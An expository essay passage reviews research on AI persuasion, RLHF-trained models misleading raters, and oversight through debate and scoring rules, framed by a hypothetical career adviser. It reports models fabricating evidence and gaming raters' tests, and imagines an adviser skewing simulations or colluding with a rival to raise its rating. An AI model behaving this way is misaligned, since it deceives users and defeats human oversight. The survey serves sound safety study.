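*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

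The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the policies, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The other persuaders were ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers. The table gives the shift in opinion compared with the control group.

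| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did not become significantly more persuasive.

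The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

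Participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The claims were about public policy, and anyone with time could have looked them up. Karin is unlikely to do better at spotting falsehoods in an account of job B, because most of the details can't be checked.

A simulation might not share the AI's advantage. An account of job B could contain hundreds of details, but invented ones, such as the train at ten to six or the rented room, are not evidence in the way a crime statistic is. The experiments did not test whether many invented details persuade people the way many facts do.

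In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. People may be harder to persuade when more than a pound is at stake.

Changing someone's opinion does not reliably change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and found that effects on opinions did not predict effects on behaviour. Giving people facts about an issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but the worst of the strategies tested for changing their behaviour. Rating an adviser is also a behaviour, so an experiment would have to measure Karin's rating directly rather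 than predict it from her beliefs about job B.

### Training a model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments on what makes an AI model persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The newest models dated from spring 2025, so the exact figures are out of date, but the comparisons between methods are still useful.

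Post-training, which follows a model's initial training, increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. The most effective kind used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model.

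An adviser could select simulations in the same way, by having a second model predict the rating each account of job B would get and showing Karin the one with the highest prediction. The method added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, possibly because their replies were too alike to leave much choice. Two simulated careers can differ far more than two replies to the same message, so the adviser would have a wider choice.

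The model's instructions also affected how far it moved opinions. The researchers tried eight prompts, including ones that told the model to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. The most effective prompt, which told it to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just told it to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

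Methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points. They estimated that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average chatbot they tested.

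The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and it was no more persuasive. The small rise makes this a weak test, but it gives some reason to doubt that forbidding fabrication would make a chatbot much less persuasive.

Talking with a model also changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. If this carries over to simulations, an account of job B would influence Karin more if she could ask questions, such as how her partner would have coped with the move, than if she could only read it.

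### Raters who approved wrong answers

Political questions often have no agreed right answer, so being persuaded to change an opinion is not necessarily a mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used questions with right answers. Raters had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a story several thousand words long, or ten minutes to judge a computer program.

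Raters approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, although the work was hardly more accurate. On questions about stories that the model got wrong both before and after one version of the training, raters accepted 47% of the wrong answers beforehand and 70% afterwards. The trained models had learned to quote selectively, make up supporting evidence, and write faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters were likely to try.

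Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this result, which had looked like direct evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The training program had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The automated scorer that stood in for human raters during training did not receive the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

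Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three versions of the experiment with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the part with human raters or rerun the other two versions. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive for models to mislead, and dispute only how strongly this experiment shows it happening in practice. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators often lack information too.

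The original result is now weak evidence about ordinary training, because a company can fix the experiment by giving the model and the scorer the rest of the story. It may be more relevant to counterfactual simulations, where the missing information does not exist. The two years in job B did not happen, so nobody can give Karin or her adviser a record of them. If training rewards accounts of those years for sounding right, the model has no correct answer to learn instead.

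### Imagining an outcome and remembering one

Kahneman and Tversky suspected that a plausible story makes its ending seem likelier than it is. An older experiment in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) gives some support. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked students to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a candidate's victory thought it more likely. Earlier work had found that people who explain how something might happen come to expect it. Carroll argued that imagining it is enough, because people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

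Later experiments found the same effect for events in people's own lives. People who imagined being arrested or winning a contest became more willing to believe it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe.

This is reasonable evidence that a vivid account of failure in job B could make failure seem more likely to Karin. But all these participants were thinking about the future, and they did the imagining themselves. Karin wouldn't have to imagine the events if she watched a film of them, which might strengthen or weaken the effect.

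AI-made pictures can also change what people remember. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 people 24 photographs and then gave them an unrelated task. Afterwards, one group saw the same photographs again. Others saw versions that AI had edited, for example by adding soldiers to a scene, or AI-generated videos based on the original or edited photographs. People who saw videos made from edited photographs reported about twice as many false memories of the originals as those who saw the originals again, and were more confident in those false memories.

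Karin has no memories of job B to distort, so the study is more relevant to the other half of her comparison, her two years at the insurer. An adviser could show her an improved version of those years, or a version of the conversation in which she asked for advice, with clearer warnings than it had really given. She could catch either change by checking her own records, but those records would not help her with job B.

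In research on political messages, Wittenberg, Tappin and others (2021, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues) found that video persuaded people only slightly more than text. The memory study might suggest a much larger difference, but the two results are compatible, since someone can remember a scene wrongly without changing their mind about a policy. A film of job B therefore won't necessarily influence Karin's rating far more than a written account.

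### Letters from two possible futures

An experiment on climate change comes closer to simulated alternatives, because it showed people two possible futures. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave American parents descriptions of 2050 with and without strong climate policies. Some read a factual report. Others read AI-generated letters describing daily life in each future, supposedly written by a stranger or by the parent's child as an adult.

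Parents who read the letters had more empathy for people living in 2050 than those who read the report, and they rated the good future as better and the bad one as worse. But support for the climate policies was almost the same in all three groups, with the letter groups within 0.05 points of the report group on a seven-point scale. Donations to a tree-planting charity did not differ significantly. A letter from the parent's own child worked no better than one from a stranger, which fits the small benefit of personalised political arguments.

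The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.3 to 0.4 points out of seven, the opposite of what Carroll's experiment would suggest. Perhaps the contrast between the two futures made the good one look implausibly good, or perhaps the letters seemed artificial. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis and did not measure whether readers trusted the letters.

Another weakness is that the analysis covered only the 1,654 parents who had opened both scenarios. That left 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups, so the letters may have put off some readers, and those who stayed may not have been comparable with the report's readers. Still, the results don't support the assumption that a moving simulation will change what people approve of. They also suggest that an honest adviser should test its accounts before using them, because even a balanced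 pair of stories can shift people's sense of what is likely.

To get a high rating, an adviser could show Karin one bad outcome instead of a balanced pair. Showing only one outcome is more like asking a student to imagine one candidate winning.

None of these experiments asked people to rate past advice after seeing a simulation of the option they had turned down. The RLHS shopping study provides the nearest evidence on ratings, but its customers learned true facts about the option they had taken. No one has measured how far a simulated job B would move Karin's rating.

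### Fading effects and distrust

The effects of persuasion fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people from their first three experiments, typically ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

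An argument's effect fades with time, which protects a voter who hears it in spring and votes in autumn but does much less for someone who gives a rating on the spot. Karin could have forgotten the account of job B by Christmas, but the company would already have used her rating to train the adviser.

Both teams also warn that it could be hard to get people to sit through a long political conversation with an AI outside a paid study, which is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass persuasion based on their figures. This concern applies less to Karin, who asked for the advice and has been wondering about job B for months.

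Telling people that AI wrote a message does not appear to protect them from being persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read the same AI-written message in favour of a policy. Some learned that an expert AI model had written it, some believed that a human policy expert had, and some received no information about the author. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive. The researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, so the result may not hold for subjects people know well. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Both caveats are more relevant to Karin's working habits, which she knows well, than to the engineering firm, about which she knows very little.

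The label also described the AI as an expert, which gave participants little reason to be suspicious. Karin has a better reason to be wary, because the company showing her the simulation of job B gains if she dislikes the job. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would tell half the participants about the company's interest before showing them the simulation, then compare the two groups' ratings of the advice.

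## Setting competing simulators against each other

Knowing that the company gains if she dislikes job B might make Karin wary, but it would not help her find what is wrong with the simulation. Another AI system could help if it had a reason to look for mistakes. This is the idea behind debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do.

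### How a debate narrows a dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

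In one example, two systems called Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to check how long an expedited passport takes, rather than compare the two holidays.

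A debate can narrow a long calculation in a similar way. Suppose Alice simulates two years of someone's life one day at a time, in 730 steps, and Bob thinks the ending is wrong. Alice states how things stood at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They split that half in two, and so on. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single day, and the judge has to check only that day.

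Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. An AI judge that saw six random pixels of an image named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game.

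The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal, but every pixel was real. Debate needs facts like these. As Irving and colleagues point out, two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals it.

### Two accounts of job B

Suppose Karin has results from two simulators. Her adviser's simulator shows job B going badly and gives it 58 points, compared with the 70 she got from job A. A rival simulator, supplied by a recruiter, shows job B going well and gives it 84. Karin would learn more if each side could run the other's simulation than if she just believed whichever she found more convincing.

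Kirfel and colleagues recommend "counter-modeling" in court cases, where one side builds a simulation to challenge the other's. If an injured pedestrian's expert presents a simulation in which the driver was speeding, the driver's lawyers might respond with one based on different assumptions, in which the pedestrian contributed to the accident. Kirfel and colleagues want both sides to have equal access to the model, in court and while they prepare. Each side could then rerun the other's simulation with changed assumptions and show the court how the result changes.

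In Karin's case, imagine that the adviser's account has her commuting to job B and the rival account has her moving house. Each side runs both simulators both ways and gets these invented scores for job B:

| | Karin commutes | Karin moves house |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's simulator | 58 | 79 |
| Rival simulator | 63 | 84 |

The two accounts differed by 26 points, of which 21 come from the assumption about moving and only five from differences between the simulators. Karin knows more than either side about whether she would have moved. If her messages from that spring show that she had already viewed flats near the engineering firm, even the adviser's simulator puts job B nine points ahead of job A.

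A rival with this much access could also catch several kinds of manipulation. If the adviser showed Karin three runs that turned out badly for her, the rival could run the same program 200 times and report that she was better off in 120 of them. If the adviser claimed that the firm would have dismissed her, the rival could show that this happened in only one run in twenty. It could also point out that an account of the firm's steady growth contradicts the public record, which shows that the firm lost its largest customer that year.

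Some errors break the laws of physics. If a crash simulation shows a car stopping from 25 mph within five metres, an opponent can calculate that the car would have to decelerate at about 12.5 m/s², far more than the 7 m/s² used earlier for good grip. The judge can check this calculation without trusting either side.

### Runs of bad luck

Repeatedly splitting a simulation in half works only if each day follows from the one before without any chance events. Otherwise, as Irving and colleagues acknowledged, a dishonest debater could choose how the chance events turn out. Suppose every month in job B has a 30% chance of being bad, regardless of earlier months. A fair simulation would make all 24 months bad only about once in 3.5 trillion runs, but a judge who checked any single month of a simulation with that result would find nothing wrong, because one bad month is plausible.

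The rival could expose this by counting the bad months, since a fair run has about seven. Irving and colleagues doubted that every misleading run would have such a clear sign. The rival could instead show another plausible run that ended well, but a dishonest rival could do the same against a fair run.

Earlier work had left open how debate could deal with random systems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) designed debates that can, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out one version step by step. One debater states the probability of each event, such as a 30% chance of a bad month. Both debaters then contribute a random number, and the combined number decides whether the event happens, so neither debater can control the outcome. If the opponent disputes the 30%, the judge draws fresh samples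 of that step and compares them with the stated probability. If the true figure were 10%, a thousand samples would contain about 100 bad months instead of 300.

In a dispute over a crash, some of the fresh samples could come from braking tests. For job B, they would have to come from the simulator or from other people's months at small engineering firms. Those months could show that 30% is wrong on average, but nobody can sample the months Karin would have had.

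### When both accounts fit the facts

Suppose the rival has exposed every hidden run and every contradiction, and the two accounts of job B still disagree. Like the *U* and 1 − *U* worlds, both fit everything on record. A fact about passports could settle the holiday debate, but no fact can settle this one, because nobody can observe how job B would have turned out. If Karin still has to name a winner, she will have to decide on style, and each side will gain by making its account more appealing.

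A better option, from Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, is to let the debaters give the same answer instead of requiring them to take opposite sides. They also want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They warn that this reward must be balanced, because debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything.

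That balance is easier to strike if the debaters argue about a range, because an opponent can show that a range is too narrow or too wide. In the earlier example, with success rates of 60% on path A and 70% on path B, the chance that B would have worked for someone who failed on A was between 25% and 100%. If a debater claims a range of 25–50%, its opponent can describe a population that fits both success rates but in which everyone who fails on A would have succeeded on B.

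If a debater claims that the range is 0–100%, its opponent can show that the success rates rule out anything below 25%. Karin could check either argument by adding up a few numbers. The debate would then end with a range that neither side can fault and a list of assumptions that would narrow it.

Weak judges may do better when AI systems try to agree than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest AI judges did 6.3% better on average with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from a single pair of models.

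### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate can also fail on questions that do have an answer. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

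Suppose the adviser's case against job B rests on a thousand small claims about the firm's customers, staff and finances, and the conclusion follows only if all of them are true. One is false, but neither side knows which. The rival may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, for instance because people at similar firms rarely do so badly. But it has to choose one claim to attack, and a guess has only a one in a thousand chance of finding the false one. If the judge checks the chosen claim and finds it sound, the adviser wins.

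Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) suggest different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then choose a claim and argue that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

Under these rules, the rival doesn't have to find the flaw. It could give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is then only about 37%. The adviser would have to show that some of the probabilities were too low. It gains nothing on average by challenging them at random, because when one claim in a thousand is false, 99.9% is the right probability for a randomly chosen claim.

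Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. An argument that needs a thousand claims to all be true is unstable, since lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% takes the conclusion from certain to unlikely. An honest prover with a correct argument of this kind would therefore lose too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and they consider it safer to reject a true argument than to accept a false one. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

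Arguments about careers are often unstable because so much can depend on a single chance event. An honest estimator might therefore defeat both the gloomy and the happy account of job B, which would be a reasonable result. The main proofs also cover only questions whose right answer, yes or no, has a proof that can be checked with the help of human judgment. If two worlds fit the record equally well, no such proof can show whether Karin would have been happier in job B.

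### What happened when people judged debates

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and is often assigned the wrong one. Karin's adviser is much like a consultant, except that it argues for its own recommendation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that people made many of their mistakes in early consultancy experiments because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

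*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results on debate. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that without a hidden text, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

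Two later studies measured people's accuracy before and after they heard the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge fact-checked claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues asked 507 people, across five experiments, about little-known scientific and technological developments.

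| Questions and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

A single adviser can talk people out of the right answer. When the adviser in the COVID-19 experiment argued against a correct judgment, people were right only 49.3% of the time afterwards.

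In the science experiment, people in the debate group started about ten points behind those in the single-adviser group, so part of their gain may be a recovery from an unlucky start. They finished about nine points ahead, but a difference of that size could be chance with groups of roughly 80 to 90 people. The COVID-19 experiment is better evidence because both groups started at about the same level, although its debaters also had reliable sources to cite.

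The way arguments are presented can sway people judging a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about which of two suspects had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to make them longer, add jargon or fallacies, or anchor readers on information given early. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only alterations that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. People also chose correctly more often when the side with the right answer spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%).

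In this experiment, the debaters weren't allowed to invent facts, but that rule did not prevent the effect. Holland and colleagues point out that even when a debate reaches the right verdict, the debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

Among people who explained their verdict, 77% of those who mentioned physical evidence were right, compared with 46% of those who didn't. This doesn't prove that telling people to look for physical evidence would help, since better reasoners may look for it anyway. A juror in a crash case could at least look at skid marks and braking distances, but Karin has almost no such evidence for job B.

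*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that a full debate may be unnecessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI judges decide whether answers to programming and logic problems were correct. Adding a critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarizing them. One critique was as good as a longer exchange. A recruiter's simulator might therefore need to reply to the adviser only once, but the reply would have to contain something Karin could check.

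All these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could measure accuracy. Better accuracy on such questions is weak evidence that debate would help with job B. Researchers could run a more relevant test with simulated systems like the robot hand in *Counterfactual World Models*, where they can find out the true counterfactual and hide it from the debaters. They could also include cases that the record cannot settle, to see whether judges accept a range or choose the more persuasive story. Without using debate, they could score simulators on options that people did try.

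### Rivals with the same blind spot

Courts have long heard from experts on opposing sides, who can favour whoever hired them without lying. In an experiment by Murrie and colleagues, published in 2013, forensic experts scored the same files differently depending on which side they thought had hired them. Simulator developers also make many judgment calls, such as whether Karin would have moved house, and those working for the adviser and the recruiter could each make these calls in their employer's favour.

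Karin can't correct for this by taking the midpoint of the two scores. Suppose a fair simulator would give job B 75 points, the adviser's gives it 55 and the rival gives it 80. Because the adviser exaggerated more than the rival, the midpoint is only 67.5, which makes job B look worse than job A, although job B would have been better on average.

The company might offer to supply both simulators itself. Irving and colleagues suggest using one model for both sides so that neither debater is much stronger than the other. They also say that one side must lose whenever the other wins, because if both could be rewarded for appearing honest, they might collude by telling lies that agree. The company could create the same problem by training both simulators on Karin's rating of the original advice. The supposed rival would then get more reward by making weak objections and letting the adviser answer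 them.

Two simulators can also mislead Karin without colluding. Suppose a fair range for job B is 70 to 90 points, but the company's model underrates small engineering firms by 20. One copy of the model argues for the top of the range and the other for the bottom, and they agree on 50 to 70. Karin concludes that job B could at best have equalled job A. Neither copy exposes the error, because both make it, and each repeats it when rerunning the other's simulation.

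Carro and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in panels of AI judges, who discussed a debate after hearing it. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed several models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy in the single-model panels fell slightly. The judges in the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mix of models or the personas mattered. It also tested judges rather than debaters.

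Karin would still do better with a rival simulator built by another developer, preferably from different data. Agreement between the two would be stronger evidence than agreement between copies, although models trained on much the same public text could be wrong about small engineering firms in the same way. Records from people who had worked at such firms could reveal that error, and either side could bring them into the debate.

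## Paying for honest forecasts about options that may not be tried

If nobody has records of how an option turns out, a judge can create some by occasionally choosing an option with a less favorable forecast. Researchers who design payments for forecasters have worked out when this is necessary and what the judge gives up by doing it. In their models, the adviser gives the judge only a probability for each option, rather than a film or life story, so the researchers can calculate exactly when lying would earn the adviser more.

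### Scoring a forecast of the weather

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment or a penalty. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Under squared error, the penalty is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, with rain counted as 1 and dry weather as 0. Her penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

If she believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, her expected penalty is

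*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The last term is zero if she reports what she believes and positive otherwise, so she does best only by being honest. A rule with this property is *strictly proper*. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) contrasts such a rule with paying an expert $5 whatever happens. The flat payment is proper because the expert gains nothing by lying, but it gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

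The other term, *q*(1 − *q*), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance. A weather forecaster can't reduce it, because her forecast has no effect on the rain.

### When the forecast decides what happens

Suppose a judge has to choose between options A and B. An adviser believes that A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 10% chance. The judge chooses the option with the higher forecast and scores the adviser by squared error on that option alone, since the other is never tried.

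If the adviser is honest, the judge takes A and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.25. If the adviser reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the judge takes B and the expected penalty is 0.09. The adviser does better because B's outcome is easier to predict, but the judge's chance of success falls from 50% to 10%.

The adviser in this example has no stake in B and is paid only for accuracy. Its record would also look excellent, because it forecast that B would probably fail, and B fails nine times out of ten. Its false forecast for A is never tested, because A is not tried. If the company scored Karin's adviser only on the jobs its clients took, the adviser could improve its score by steering every client to predictable employers and disparaging the others.

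Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the judge always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option the adviser's only best choice. Part of the reason is that the judge can't test a forecast about an option that isn't taken. If two advisers both give A a 50% chance of success, but one gives B 10% and the other gives it 30%, the judge takes A either way, so no payment can depend on which of them is right about B. Hudson (2024) infers from this result in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a rule that treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which ones the judge wants, can't even guarantee that the judge ends up with the better option.

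Their result undermined Robin Hanson's 1999 proposal for *decision markets*, in which each option has its own betting market and people earn money by improving on the previous forecast. The organiser takes the option with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets put developer A's chance at 60% and developer B's at 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she says so, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved B's forecast. If she also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and she profits from improving A's forecast.

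### Trying every option some of the time

The same 2011 paper contains a remedy. The judge gives every option some chance of selection, picks one at random using those chances, and divides the adviser's score by the chance of selecting that option.

Suppose the judge takes the option with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest adviser's expected penalty is then

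0.9 × (0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34

If the adviser reports 5% for A, the judge favours B. But the judge still tries A one time in ten, and A then succeeds half the time. The average penalty for that forecast, before scaling, is 0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.05², or about 0.45. The lie therefore costs

0.9 × (0.09 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.45 / 0.1) = 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.54

The chances cancel, so the adviser expects the same penalty as if the judge tested both options every time, and no longer gains by steering the judge towards B.

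Chen and colleagues compare the judge to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If students know which question she will mark, they neglect the others. They have reason to prepare for every question if she might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones she rarely marks. Chen and colleagues also proved that a decision market cannot be strictly proper if any option has no chance of being chosen.

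### What the lottery costs

To get honest forecasts, the judge must sometimes take the worse option. She can do this less often, but the penalties then vary more. The table shows this for an honest adviser in the example, whose expected penalty is 0.34 in every row.

| Chance of trying B | Judge's overall chance of success | Penalty if the judge tries B and it succeeds | Standard deviation of the penalty |
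|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 46% | 8.1 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 49.6% | 81 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 49.96% | 810 | 8.1 |

In the last row, an adviser that has done nothing wrong faces a one in 10,000 chance of a penalty more than 2,000 times the average. Few human advisers would accept that risk. The theory assumes that advisers care only about the average, but a cautious one might distort its forecasts to avoid such a large penalty.

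The most an organiser could owe for a good forecast grows without limit as the option's chance of being tried shrinks. Her budget therefore sets a minimum for that chance. If a forecast could earn at most £1 before the payment is divided by the chance, and she has £50, she must give every option at least a 2% chance. She can give the rest to the favourite.

The judge's promise to follow the draw is also hard to believe. Once she has seen forecasts of 50% and 10%, she has every reason to choose A, whichever option the draw selects. If the adviser expects this, he can again gain by lying. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who promises to risk hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible". According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact chances in advance, but they must trust that every option has some chance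 of being chosen. An outside party could run the draw, but the judge would still have to obey it.

The remedy has worked in practice where the worse option did little harm. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists bet on whether 41 published findings would hold up if someone repeated the experiments. The organisers promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the remaining 17 chosen at random. They scaled up payoffs by the inverse of each study's chance of selection, so a bet on one of those 17 counted 8.5 times as much. Of the 12 highest-priced studies, 83% held up, compared with 33% of the 12 lowest-priced.

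This is encouraging, though the groups are small. The experiment had no comparison market without the random picks, so we can't tell whether the lottery made anyone more honest. The stakes were also lower than in a career decision, since repeating a study with a middling price wastes some money at worst, while taking the wrong job could waste years.

### Asking for less, or asking two advisers

A judge who does not want to choose options at random can ask for less information. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider an adviser that recommends one option, which the judge always takes. They show that the judge can reward honesty only about which option is best and how good it will be on average. If the judge also rewarded accurate predictions of how much the results will vary, for example, the adviser would have a reason to favour predictable options.

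One solution is to sell the adviser shares that each pay £1 if the chosen option succeeds. Suppose the first share costs 1p, the second 2p, and so on, and the adviser thinks A has a 50% chance of success and B a 10% chance. If it recommends A, it will buy shares until the price reaches 50p, which reveals its forecast, and expect a profit of £12.25. If it recommends B, it will stop at 10p and expect only 45p, so it recommends A. The judge must never let an adviser bet against the chosen option, since it could then profit by recommending one it expects to fail.

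Shares suit a firm with a market value, but Karin's working life doesn't have one. Hudson objects that the judge has to specify what she values before she can pay for it, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes her values or her ability to report them honestly. If the company tied the shares to Karin's rating instead, the adviser would profit from her approval, and a gloomy film about job B could raise the shares' price.

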